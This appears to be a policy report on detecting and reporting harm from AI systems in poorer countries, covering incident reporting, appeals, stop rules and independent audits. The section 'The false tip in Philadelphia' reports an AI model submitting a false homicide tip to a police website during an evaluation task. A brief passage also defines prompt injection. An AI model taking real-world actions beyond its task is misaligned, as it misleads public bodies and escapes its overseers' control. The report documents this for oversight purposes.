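A team that reviews small samples will usually miss rare dangerous answers. Nurses, patients and relatives are more likely to notice the resulting harm, but their observations are useful only if they reach someone who can change the system.

### From one patient to a decision

In the invented X-ray example, a woman with tuberculosis went home untreated after an update changed how the program scored images from older machines. Suppose she returns ten weeks later, thinner and coughing blood, and a sputum test is positive. The nurse looks up the earlier visit and sees that the program had cleared her.

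One missed case is weak evidence that the program is faulty, because it misses about one case in eight even when it works properly. The nurse may therefore be told that such misses are normal. The table shows what happens to her report next.

| Step | Who must know | Evidence to keep | How the report gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse notices the miss | Senior nurse, the same day | X-ray, score, program version, machine, sputum result | She blames the disease, or fears that others will blame her |
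| Clinic sends a one-page report | District programme manager, within a day | The nurse's own words and the patient's condition | The form waits for the next supervision visit |
| District looks for similar cases | Vendor, regulator and other districts with the program, within a week | A copy of the logs, made before anyone changes the software | The vendor fixes the fault quietly and the district closes the file |
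| Manager or regulator decides | All 14 clinics and the funder | The decision and the reasons for it | Each office assumes that another has the authority |
| Clinics trace patients | People the program may have wrongly cleared | Lists of those reached, tested and not found | Staff restore the service and forget the people already sent home |

The third step takes an engineer one morning. Suppose five of the 14 clinics have old machines, and the district has stored X-rays that those machines took of 50 patients with confirmed tuberculosis, including some whom the program originally cleared. Before the update, 44 of the 50 scored above the threshold (88%). When the engineer resubmits the same images after it, only 33 do (66%). Images from newer machines score as they did before. The district can now reproduce the fault, and a vendor would find that much harder to dismiss than one nurse's report.

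The five clinics see about 5,350 adults in three months, and at 2% prevalence roughly 107 of them have tuberculosis. Because of the fault, the clinics would have sent home about 24 more of those 107 than usual. If 8% of all patients scored between 0.50 and the threshold of 0.60, the clinics could invite those roughly 430 people back and test them for $4,300. Some of the 24 will have scored below 0.50, so staff should also tell patients who scored below 0.50 to return if they are still coughing.

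Sometimes a district has no regulator to report to, as with Penda's tool, which Kenya's device regulator declined to oversee. The district should then send its report to the health ministry and keep proof that it did.

### What drug safety monitoring offers

Medicines regulators have collected reports like the nurse's for decades. WHO began an international programme in 1968, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. National centres send their reports to VigiBase, a shared database run by a centre in Uppsala, Sweden.

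Most of these reports are voluntary, and most harm is never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reported drug side effects with those that occurred, and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Losses at successive steps can produce such a figure. For example, if nurses recognise one missed case in five and write down half of those, and managers forward half of what they receive, only 5% of missed cases are forwarded.

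Reporting is weaker still in poorer countries. Aagaard and colleagues (2012) found that low-income countries sent between 0 and 21 reports per million inhabitants a year to VigiBase, while high-income countries sent between 3 and 613. At 21 per million, a country of 50 million people would collect about 1,050 reports a year on all its medicines. Joining an international system evidently doesn't produce reports by itself. Ampadu and colleagues (2016) found that 35 African countries had joined the WHO programme by 2015, but their reports made up only 0.88% of VigiBase.

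A few reports can be enough to reveal a problem when the harm is unusual. Thalidomide caused limb defects that were otherwise so rare that individual doctors noticed them. The harms an AI system might cause, such as missed tuberculosis, wrong doses and refused benefits, also happened before AI, so a few extra cases are hard to notice. Voluntary reports also can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

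For new medicines, some countries therefore add active follow-up. In cohort event monitoring, staff at selected clinics list everyone who starts a drug and later ask them about any new illness, whether or not anyone suspects the drug caused it. Ghana, Nigeria and other countries have used this method for malaria medicines. Following 10,000 people gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 3,300.

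A district could do something similar at its sentinel clinics by phoning 300 people eight weeks after the X-ray program cleared them. At five minutes each, the calls would take 25 hours. If the response rate is as low as in Penda's first study, the district will reach only about 120 people. That is too few to measure how often the program misses tuberculosis, but anyone who still has a cough can come in for a test. Callers should ask about the cough, not the software, just as callers in Telangana asked farmers only whether their cheques had come.

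Administrative records can replace complaints as a way to detect harm when they capture a system's decisions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee and documented delays and rejections, broken down by caste, without any worker having to complain first.

### Why harm from AI is harder to report

A patient who takes a pill usually knows it, and the packet gives the drug's name and batch number. The woman at the X-ray clinic may not know that software read her image. Even if she does, she has no reason to doubt the result, and people who are told they are healthy rarely ask for a second opinion. Her later illness looks like the natural course of tuberculosis rather than the result of an error.

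The nurse who uses a chatbot on her own phone can see its answer but may not recognise that the dose is wrong. If she does, reporting the error means admitting that she used an unapproved tool. A promise not to punish staff for unofficial use should therefore cover incident reports as well as the inventory.

Reports about AI systems are also harder to combine over time than reports about drugs. A drug may keep the same formula for 30 years, so reports from different years can be combined. An AI vendor may replace a version before the third report about it arrives, and a report that doesn't name the version can't be combined with others.

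Patients who seek compensation may also struggle to prove who was responsible for the harm. *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region*, a WHO policy brief summarised by Latest Health News (2026), warns that the complexity of AI systems can make fault and causation difficult to establish, and that uncertainty about who is responsible can leave gaps in accountability. The brief concerns Europe, where patients generally have better access to records and lawyers than patients of the 14 clinics would.

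The clinics could remove part of the problem with a printed slip:

> A computer program read your X-ray today and did not find signs of tuberculosis. It can be wrong. If you are still coughing in two weeks, come back and show this slip. You can also call or text this number for free.

The slip has the date, score and version printed at the bottom, so the next nurse has most of the evidence she needs. Staff should read it aloud to anyone who can't read. Some people will come back with an ordinary cough, and the clinics should count those visits among the program's drawbacks.

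### HealthAI's network and the public databases

The district would want to know if the same program failed in another country first. HealthAI, the Geneva agency that is building a directory of AI health tools, also runs the Global Regulatory Network. It lists ten member countries: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Zambia. The United Kingdom joined first, in June 2025, and Portugal most recently, in July 2026. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* reports that Rwanda had finalised an agreement to join in early 2026, but neither Rwanda nor Kenya is on the list.

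Members share knowledge and methods, and receive training and an assessment of their regulatory systems. The membership agreement sets terms for sharing data with the directory and with a Global Early Warning System, through which members are supposed to report adverse events and coordinate responses. The UK government said one purpose of joining was to share early warnings.

The warning system isn't running yet, so it hasn't handled a real incident. HealthAI spent 2026 building the infrastructure and plans to start beta testing in the first quarter of 2027. At its London forum on 18 November 2026, HealthAI (2026) scheduled a beta launch for the directory but no launch for the warning system. A ministry that joined today would get useful technical help but would still have to learn of foreign incidents from vendors, the press and direct contact with other regulators.

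Even when finished, the system would depend on what its members submit, as VigiBase does. HealthAI had 18 staff in 2025, and it will need national offices to find and investigate cases. Its funders include governments and foundations, but also Amazon Web Services, Johnson & Johnson and Merck KGaA. Before joining, a ministry should ask whether companies can see or delay alerts about their own products, whether members may publish alerts, and whether the system will accept reports about general-purpose chatbots that no regulator has registered.

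The public databases are a weak substitute. The American regulator's database of device reports covers devices on the US market, so a tuberculosis program sold only in Africa and Asia may not appear there. It also contains few reports about AI. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and 2021. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm to a patient. A database that receives most of its reports from manufacturers may miss many such problems.

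The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover more than medicine, but both rely heavily on news reports. They are unlikely to include an error in a rural clinic that no journalist covered, or that a local paper covered only in Dholuo. Nobody can calculate what share of incidents in poorer countries they miss, because no full count exists for comparison. Searching them for a vendor's name still takes only ten minutes, and any result is a good reason to ask questions, though finding nothing is hardly any evidence that a system is safe.

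### Lost rations in Telangana

People who lose a benefit at least know that something has happened. Officials in Telangana have used Samagra Vedika, the record-linking system that Amnesty International could not audit, to look for households too well off to qualify for subsidised food.

In January 2024, Al Jazeera reported on Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw. In 2021 the system tagged him as a car owner, apparently by wrongly matching him with a man named Syed Hyder Ali. The family lost its right to subsidised food while he was dying of cancer. Bee went from office to office to explain that they had no car, but officials trusted the software. Her case eventually reached India's Supreme Court.

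The state had cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, and rejected about 142,000 new applications, without giving notice. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field. About 492,000 households applied for a review. Of the first 205,734 that officials processed, they found 15,471 eligible, or 7.5%.

The review shows that at least 15,471 households lost food they were entitled to. The percentage doesn't measure the software's error rate, because not every cancellation came from Samagra Vedika, many households never applied, and the reviewing officials may have relied on the same records.

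A notice could have prevented Bee's loss at very little cost. It would have needed to give the reason and the evidence, for example "our records show that Syed Ali owns a car with this registration number", and allow the family 30 days to reply before anything changed. Anyone comparing the two names would have seen the problem. A letter saying only that the household was ineligible would have left her with nothing specific to disprove.

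An appeal would have helped only if the person deciding it could overrule the match. Bee reached officials repeatedly, but they trusted the software's output over her account. The state could have put the burden of proof on the department, so that a card stayed valid unless an official had visited the home or confirmed the car's owner.

Continuing rations during an appeal is the most expensive of the three protections. On the review's figures, about 12 ineligible households would have kept their rations for each eligible household that did. The state could reasonably worry about that cost if appeals took years. If they took a month, the state would give about 12 ineligible households an extra month of subsidised grain to spare one poor family a month without food, which is easier to defend. A deadline for the department therefore limits the state's spending as well as protecting the claimant.

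### Kenya's means test for health contributions

In October 2024 Kenya replaced its health insurance fund with the Social Health Authority. Salaried workers pay 2.75% of their wages. Most other households pay 2.75% of their income, which the authority estimates from their answers to questions about things like housing and possessions, with a minimum payment of 300 shillings a month. These households have to pay for a year in advance.

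This kind of estimate, called a proxy means test, is a statistical prediction with large errors for individual households. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) tested such methods on survey data from nine African countries and found that they correctly excluded many people who weren't poor but also excluded many who were.

Suppose a family earns 8,000 shillings a month but has a good roof that a relative paid for, and the formula estimates its monthly income at 30,000. The family should pay the minimum, 3,600 shillings a year. Instead, it must pay 9,900, more than a month's income, before anyone in the family can use the insurance.

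When a wrong match ended a family's benefit in Telangana, the family knew it. A Kenyan family with a bill it can't afford may not pay, and the authority will record that it failed to contribute. The error then looks like a lack of interest in insurance and won't appear in a count of formal complaints. The authority could look for such errors by visiting a random sample of households that received an estimate but never paid.

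A useful notice would show the estimated income and the answers used to estimate it. Most people know roughly what they earn, so they could spot a large mistake. Kenya's 2023 act provides for a tribunal to hear disputes, but a family won't go to one over 6,300 shillings. A community health worker with authority to correct the answers and refer unusual cases upwards would be better suited to a dispute of this size.

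The equivalent of an interim payment would be interim cover, which would let the family pay the minimum and use the insurance while somebody reviewed the estimate. If the family lost the appeal, it would owe the difference. Some households would appeal just to delay paying, which the authority could limit by allowing each household one appeal a year unless its circumstances changed. The authority should also publish what share of appeals succeed, because a high share would mean that the formula needs correcting, including for households that never appealed.

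### Complaints to development banks

People harmed by a system that a development bank paid for may have another place to complain. The World Bank has an Inspection Panel, and its private-sector arm has its own office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. The African and Inter-American development banks have similar bodies. Two or more affected people can bring a case to the Inspection Panel, usually after raising the problem with World Bank staff.

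None of these bodies works like a court. The Inspection Panel examines whether the World Bank followed its own policies, not whether a vendor's model was accurate or a ministry broke the law. It can't award compensation, order a ministry to restore someone's benefits or make a company hand over logs. It reports to the bank's board, which can approve a plan of corrective action. Many of the complaint bodies also offer mediation, in which the parties can agree on any remedy, including payment.

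The lending bank decides whether to stop funding a project. In December 2015 the World Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after residents complained, among other things, of sexual abuse by contractors' workers. The complaint helped bring about that decision, but families had already suffered serious harm that cancelling a loan does not repair.

Such a complaint is far too slow for someone who has lost this month's food. It better suits a fault that affects many people and that the ministry refuses to investigate, because the bank can make a review a condition of its next payment. The complaint should explain which of the bank's policies the project broke, for example by failing to assess the risks to the people affected or to provide a working complaints channel. These bodies cover only their own bank's projects, so the claimant needs another route if a foundation or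 a vendor's free credits paid for the tool.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Public bodies in rich countries can also depend on an AI company to tell them what its system did. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's tip form, indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

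The police didn't know until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then searched their records and found the tip, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

The harm was small, and Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unintended behaviour, describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal, and reports that the company notified each US government agency involved. But the police had the false tip on their server for almost three months and had no way to tell that an AI model had produced it.

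A contract clause on reporting incidents would not have helped, because Philadelphia wasn't a customer. The model reached the police through a public web page, and it could reach a clinic's appointment form or a ministry's complaints page in any country the same way. A regulator that relies on vendors to report will hear only about incidents that they detect and decide to disclose. Anthropic also withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but other organisations can't use the report to find out whether anything similar happened to them.

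A small ministry can prepare for this cheaply. It can keep submissions to its public forms for a year, including those the spam filter rejects, with the time and network address of each. It can also publish an address for reports from AI companies and security researchers, and have a named person read what arrives there. If a vendor writes, the ministry can find the record in minutes, as the police could.

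### A written stop rule

Nobody should have to work out who may switch off a system on the day it goes wrong. The X-ray district could adopt these triggers before launch:

| Trigger | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One report of a serious miss | Engineer | Resubmit stored images within two working days; the program keeps running |
| A fault the engineer can reproduce | District programme manager | Within 24 hours, restrict the program wherever the fault may apply |
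| Sensitivity below 70% in a local test | District programme manager or regulator | Nobody goes home on the score alone |
| A version change without notice, or a week without logs | District programme manager | Use the fallback until the stored images give the expected scores |
| No useful reply from the vendor in five working days | Regulator | No new clinics may join, and other buyers get a warning |

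One report is enough reason for a simple check, though not for stopping the program. If only 5% of missed cases lead to a report, the five clinics with old machines would send about one report every five months when the program works properly, and about one every seven weeks when the fault is present. Even with the fault, a rule that required two reports in the same month would be met in only about one month in eight.

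The rule also needs a short text on authority:

The programme manager, or the deputy on duty, may restrict or stop the AI system without asking the vendor, the funder or the ministry, and will not face discipline for a decision made in good faith. The manager will tell all clinics by phone and text message the same day. The system may restart only when the engineer has repeated the failed test and a clinician outside the programme has agreed in writing.

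Deciding when to restart a system is harder than deciding to stop it, because there is usually pressure to restart. The vendor wants to be paid, clinics have queues, and a minister may have opened the service on television. The rule should still set a deadline, perhaps two weeks after a stop, for the manager to restart the program, extend the stop with reasons, or end the service. Without a deadline, patients could lose a good tool for months because nobody reviewed the stop.

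Stopping a system can also cause harm. Without it, the clinics would send everyone with symptoms for a sputum test, which would find at most 74% of cases if the share of patients without symptoms were the same here as in the Philippine survey. The next table compares what the clinics would catch in an average week, assuming 2% prevalence.

| Tuberculosis cases a week | Five clinics with old machines | Nine other clinics |
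|---|---|---|
| Among the people who come | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Caught if the program works properly | 7.3 | 13.1 |
| Caught with the fault | 5.4 | Not affected |
| Caught by asking about symptoms, at most | 6.1 | 11.0 |

At the five clinics, the fallback is probably a little better than the faulty program. At the other nine, stopping the program would leave at least two more people with tuberculosis undetected every week. The manager should therefore restrict the program at the five clinics and leave it running at the nine, while the engineer keeps checking images from the newer machines. If the laboratory has room, testing everyone at the five clinics until the vendor restores the old version would be better still, and would take about 410 tests a week.

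Other systems need different fallbacks. If the county stops its maternal health chatbot, about 330 messages a day will go unanswered. Answering them all by hand, at five minutes each, would take nearly 28 hours of nurses' time a day, which the county doesn't have. It could instead send everyone a fixed message listing the danger signs and the nearest open hospital, and have a nurse call back the women whose messages mention one of those signs. Women with routine questions would have to wait for their next clinic visit.

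Benefit payments should never stop because the software has been stopped. The safest fallback is usually to keep paying everyone on the last list that officials checked and to add new applicants by hand. Some ineligible people will get money for a few more weeks, but the ministry can estimate that cost in advance and set aside money for it. If the ministry waits until the model fails to request the money, the finance department may refuse, and the manager will have to choose between using a faulty model and making no payments.

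## Arranging independent audits and paying for them

A manager deciding whether to stop a system usually relies on evidence from the vendor, the deployer's own staff or an auditor hired by one of them. All three may lose something if the evidence is unfavorable. An auditor who wants to be rehired has reason to please the client, and a disappointed client can look for a more lenient auditor. Financial accounts, food safety and credit ratings all depend on auditors in this position. The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from factories in India.

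### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The safeguards were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

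The researchers worked with the state's pollution board on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the work and a modest profit.
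- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

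Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

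The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules placed 39% of plants just below the dust limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

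The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but over 70% of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore mattered most to plants that risked severe penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them was necessary. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. A ministry that copied only the random assignment, the cheapest part, might not get the same results, because a plant could still pay for a good report if nobody checked the auditor's work.

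### Why doubling inspections did less

The same team tested extra government inspections on a larger group of 961 plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), their report for the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Recently retired board staff made additional visits to half of the plants, which raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year. Citations for violations more than doubled, but costly penalties such as closure hardly increased. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, but this could have been chance.

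The researchers suggest two reasons. The board saves its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and extra random visits catch few of them. The board may also have known about most of them already. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) later estimated that inspections reduce pollution three times as much when the board chooses the targets as when the same number are random. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution, so it could have targeted its visits even better.

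An AI oversight office should direct most extra visits to systems it already has reason to suspect, and decide how it will respond to a bad result before sending anyone. It still needs some random checks, including checks on the auditors.

### How the experiment became policy

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the research, reports that the board approved the reforms in 2012 and that the board's revised scheme of January 2015 cites the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed price for each audit.

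Gujarat had unusual advantages. 3ie points to its history of court supervision, its active citizens, and agreement among factories, auditors and officials that the old system was failing. Manufacturers had asked the courts to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never used the reports. Pande (2016), one of the researchers, recounts in a teaching case that the High Court kept the audits in 2010 and ordered the board to act on them.

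India has since adopted national rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for random assignment, but considers auditors' capacity and independence, enforcement and funding unresolved. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The effect in Gujarat may also have weakened since the experiment, which lasted only two years. The researchers warn that back-checkers could start colluding with auditors.

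### Thirty systems and five auditors

Suppose a country has thirty AI systems that matter enough to audit and five organisations able to audit them, perhaps two university groups, two small firms and a hospital's statistics unit. The ten riskiest systems get a full audit every year, and the other twenty get a light assessment every second year. Each auditor then does two full audits and two light assessments a year. All these figures are invented.

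| Yearly cost | US dollars |
|---|---|
| 10 full audits at $20,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 light assessments at $4,000 | 40,000 |
| Back-checks of a fifth of the cases in every audit and assessment | 30,000 |
| Laboratory tests, translation and access to models | 15,000 |
| Part-time coordinator and publication | 15,000 |
| Total | 300,000 |

This comes to $10,000 per system. Gujarat's reforms cost much less, adding about $580 a year to what each plant already paid, partly because chemists have standard methods for measuring smoke and wastewater.

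If the thirty contracts are worth $10 million a year, a levy of 3% would pay for the scheme. A vendor with a $2 million contract would pay $60,000 and one with a $50,000 contract would pay $1,500. The levy should also apply to the market value of free credits and donated software, because a vendor could otherwise avoid it by giving the system away for the first few years. A body outside the ministries that use the systems should hold the money.

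The coordinator would exclude any auditor that helped build a system or advises its vendor, then choose from the rest in a public draw. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Two years with the same system, followed by a compulsory change, would be a reasonable compromise.

Copying the 20% back-check exactly would work poorly with so few audits. On the published figures, a firm in Gujarat could expect roughly four or five back-checks a year. If the country repeated one audit in five, an auditor with four jobs a year would have no back-checks in about 41% of years. It is better to repeat a fifth of the cases within every job, so that each auditor knows somebody will check part of the work. The back-checker should come from outside the group of five, perhaps from a university in a neighbouring country. If the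 auditors checked each other, each would have reason to be lenient with a colleague who might check its work the next year.

Suppose an auditor grades 300 of a chatbot's answers and the back-checker regrades 60. They disagree about ten, and the auditor was more lenient in nine of those. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the auditor would be more lenient in nine or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. The coordinator should ask for an explanation before suspecting dishonesty, since the back-checker may simply be stricter. If the same back-checker finds no such pattern with the other four auditors, strictness is a less likely cause, and the coordinator should expect a more convincing explanation from the auditor.

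An accuracy bonus is riskier in AI audits than it was in Gujarat, because an auditor could earn it by guessing what the back-checker will think. The coordinator could limit the bonus to questions with a definite answer, such as whether the reported error rate matches the stored records.

### What does not transfer from factories

Gujarat's auditors measured dust against a legal limit, using the same equipment and procedures as the back-checkers. The tuberculosis X-ray program comes closest to this arrangement among the systems in this country's inventory. Auditors can check its X-ray readings against laboratory results, and the office can set a minimum sensitivity that the program must meet.

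No law sets a limit on how many families a child-welfare score may wrongly flag for each child it helps to protect, and social workers may disagree about which children are in danger. Without a fixed standard, an auditor who wants to please a client can choose a flattering measure without falsifying anything, as the builders of the Latin American model did with their headline figure of 0.94. The office should therefore choose the measure and the pass mark before it draws an auditor.

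A vendor may replace a model within ten days of an audit, whereas a chimney usually emits much the same smoke over that time. The deployer therefore needs to keep the records and, where the contract allows, the version that the auditor tested.

Plants in both groups also knew when the auditor would come, so they could have run their filters just for the visit. Similarly, a vendor could give an auditor a specially prepared test account. The auditor can avoid this by randomly sampling past cases from the deployer's logs.

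The regulator in Gujarat could also penalize plants. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the sampled plants that submitted audits. An office that cannot restrict a system, withhold payment or publish a finding should not expect a vendor to respond as those plants did.

### What auditors have managed with different kinds of access

The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the published audit of Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospitals about deteriorating patients. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's firm, carried out the audit and needed only moderate access. The developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital, with each patient's score, the threshold, the program's prediction and the actual outcome. The auditors also interviewed developers and clinical staff.

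The auditors found that the program predicted death about twice as often as patients died. It predicted that 31.2% of men would die, and 17.4% did. For women, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. The developer had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to keep missed cases to 5% or 6%. The auditors recommended a warning to hospitals about the weaker results for women under 40, and advised the developer to recalibrate the program and publish its errors by group.

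This is useful evidence about one hospital. By 2021 the program ran in 40 hospitals and clinics, and each hospital's medical team negotiated its own alert thresholds, so the errors may differ elsewhere. The developer also supplied the data. A stronger audit would have drawn records at random from several hospitals.

Eticas also carried out thirteen light assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026 with GIZ, the German development agency. Project teams shared documents, code, training data and models. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. For a Ugandan program that estimates coffee yields from photographs, Eticas advised balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before releasing them.

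An AI farming adviser used in Kenya and India had a more worrying gap. Its builders had tested its answers carefully, but they had no plan for AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a model misbehave. A team that fixed such faults gained no certificate or advantage in winning contracts, so a ministry could encourage repairs by giving assessed products some credit in its tenders.

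The auditors of the child-welfare model had the broadest data, 280 variables on 3.9 million children, but they got it under a confidentiality agreement and still can't name the country. A caseworker who reads their anonymised findings therefore can't be sure whether they concern the model she uses.

| Access | Example | What auditors could learn | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, in confidence | Child-welfare model | Errors, missing groups and a poorly chosen target | Whether anyone acted on the report |
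| Scores and outcomes | Robot Laura | Errors by age and sex | Performance at other hospitals |
| Code, data and documents | GIZ assessments | Faults in design and security | Long-term effects on users |
| An ordinary customer's account | Face recognition services in India | Worse results on Indian faces | How a public agency would use the result |
| Public documents only | Colombia's Sisbén IV welfare classification | How officials say the system works | Whether it works that way |

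Outsiders can learn a good deal without permission. They can pay for a commercial service and test it, collect people's experiences, or analyse public payment records, as LibTech India did. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the AI "black box" is largely a myth, because evaluation mostly requires attention to outcomes rather than access to a model's weights.

Their own work supports only part of this. An outsider studying outcomes can find that people lost money or went untreated, but would have struggled to discover that the child-welfare model was trained without data on 16- and 17-year-olds.

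An auditor with little bargaining power should first ask for scores, thresholds and outcomes for a random sample of cases. The auditor can learn more about harm from these than from the code, and the vendor has less reason to call them trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the auditor can publish the refusal along with what outside tests found, much as Amnesty International did in Telangana.

### Is money or capacity the obstacle?

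Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue in their July 2026 paper that audits are rare because nobody with power over a system has to pay for them. They expect skilled auditors to appear once there is steady work. They want every funder of AI in poorer countries to require an independent evaluation, include it in the project's budget, and secure the right to publish before anyone knows the findings. Firms like theirs would profit from such a rule, so the argument needs independent support.

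Advocates of independent audits cite medical research as a precedent. In 2005, journal editors began to require researchers to register trials in advance, and registrations at the main American registry tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded trials on heart disease, the share with positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in heart research could explain some of that fall. The example is better evidence for choosing the measure in advance and publishing the result than for hiring auditors.

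Their example of financial auditing also shows a risk. American securities law created a large profession in the 1930s by requiring audits, but companies still hire their own auditors. If a funder required each grantee to find an auditor, the AI audit industry that resulted could have the same conflict of interest that corrupted the reports in Gujarat, so the funder should pay auditors through a pool instead.

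Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that, "to our knowledge", no major funder requires independent evaluation. This is plausible but unconfirmed. They point out that the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework does not mention AI, but they don't present a review of grant agreements, few of which are public. Funders do pay for some evaluations, including the Penda trial and the studies under EVAH, but that is different from requiring one for every risky system. A ministry can check the claim for its own projects by asking each funder for the relevant clause.

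The opposing view is that skills, data and institutions have to come first. Dias describes countries where training is expensive, specialists leave for better pay abroad, and certification bodies lack the staff to cover AI. Data protection law can also make testing harder. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use costly methods that keep data on local devices, although anonymising the data might have given similar protection for much less. Governments dealing with hunger or violence may reasonably give AI audits a lower priority.

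Some of these problems come from a lack of money. Dias reports initial budgets for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. But more money can't immediately fix a shortage of experienced people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development. Two percent of that would pay for 350 to 600 full audits a year at $20,000 each. At two full audits per team, as in the invented scheme, that would take 175 to 300 teams. Many funders would end up hiring firms from rich countries or accepting poor work.

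The Gujarat experiment gives some support to the funding argument, because auditors there already had the skill to do accurate work but the old system didn't reward it. Several reputable auditors had cut back their audit work because they couldn't do it honestly and make a profit, and firms already in the market became more accurate when the terms changed. But Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, as well as laboratories and engineering colleges to check the firms' work, so the experiment is little evidence of what would happen in a country that has to train its first auditors.

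The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the gap is not fundamentally a capacity problem, but they also call institutions the hardest constraint they face, and one of their headings describes state capacity as "the binding constraint". Waiting until a country has a complete audit profession would leave its auditors with no audits to practise on. A sensible funder could begin with systems that affect people's health, income or liberty, and require each foreign audit team to include local staff who will lead the next audit. Part of the money should go to the office that has to act on the report.

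### Small developers and paper compliance

A $20,000 audit is a minor expense for a multinational vendor, but it could take most of the income from a local developer's only contract. A flat requirement might therefore push out the companies that know local languages best and leave the market to foreign ones. A levy based on contract value avoids the worst of these effects. A new product with few users could start with a light assessment, and several developers that use the same underlying model could share the general tests. Auditors face a similar risk. Dias warns that strict professional standards can drive local practitioners out of business.

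New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how a mandatory audit can become a formality. The yearly bias audit compares how often a tool favours different groups overall, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that the few employers that published one reported acceptable results. The others may not all have broken the law, because some may have decided it did not apply to them. In the Gujarat experiment, roughly 30% of plants each year submitted no audit despite the threat of closure, usually claiming that they weren't eligible.

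Even an honest audit can miss discrimination if it looks only at totals. Here is an invented example of a tool that screens applicants for two kinds of job:

| | Women who pass | Men who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 180 of 300 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Warehouse jobs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 130 of 300 (43%) |
| All jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

Women pass slightly more often than men overall, but less than half as often for warehouse jobs. An auditor paid by the employer has little reason to check the warehouse results separately unless the rules require it.

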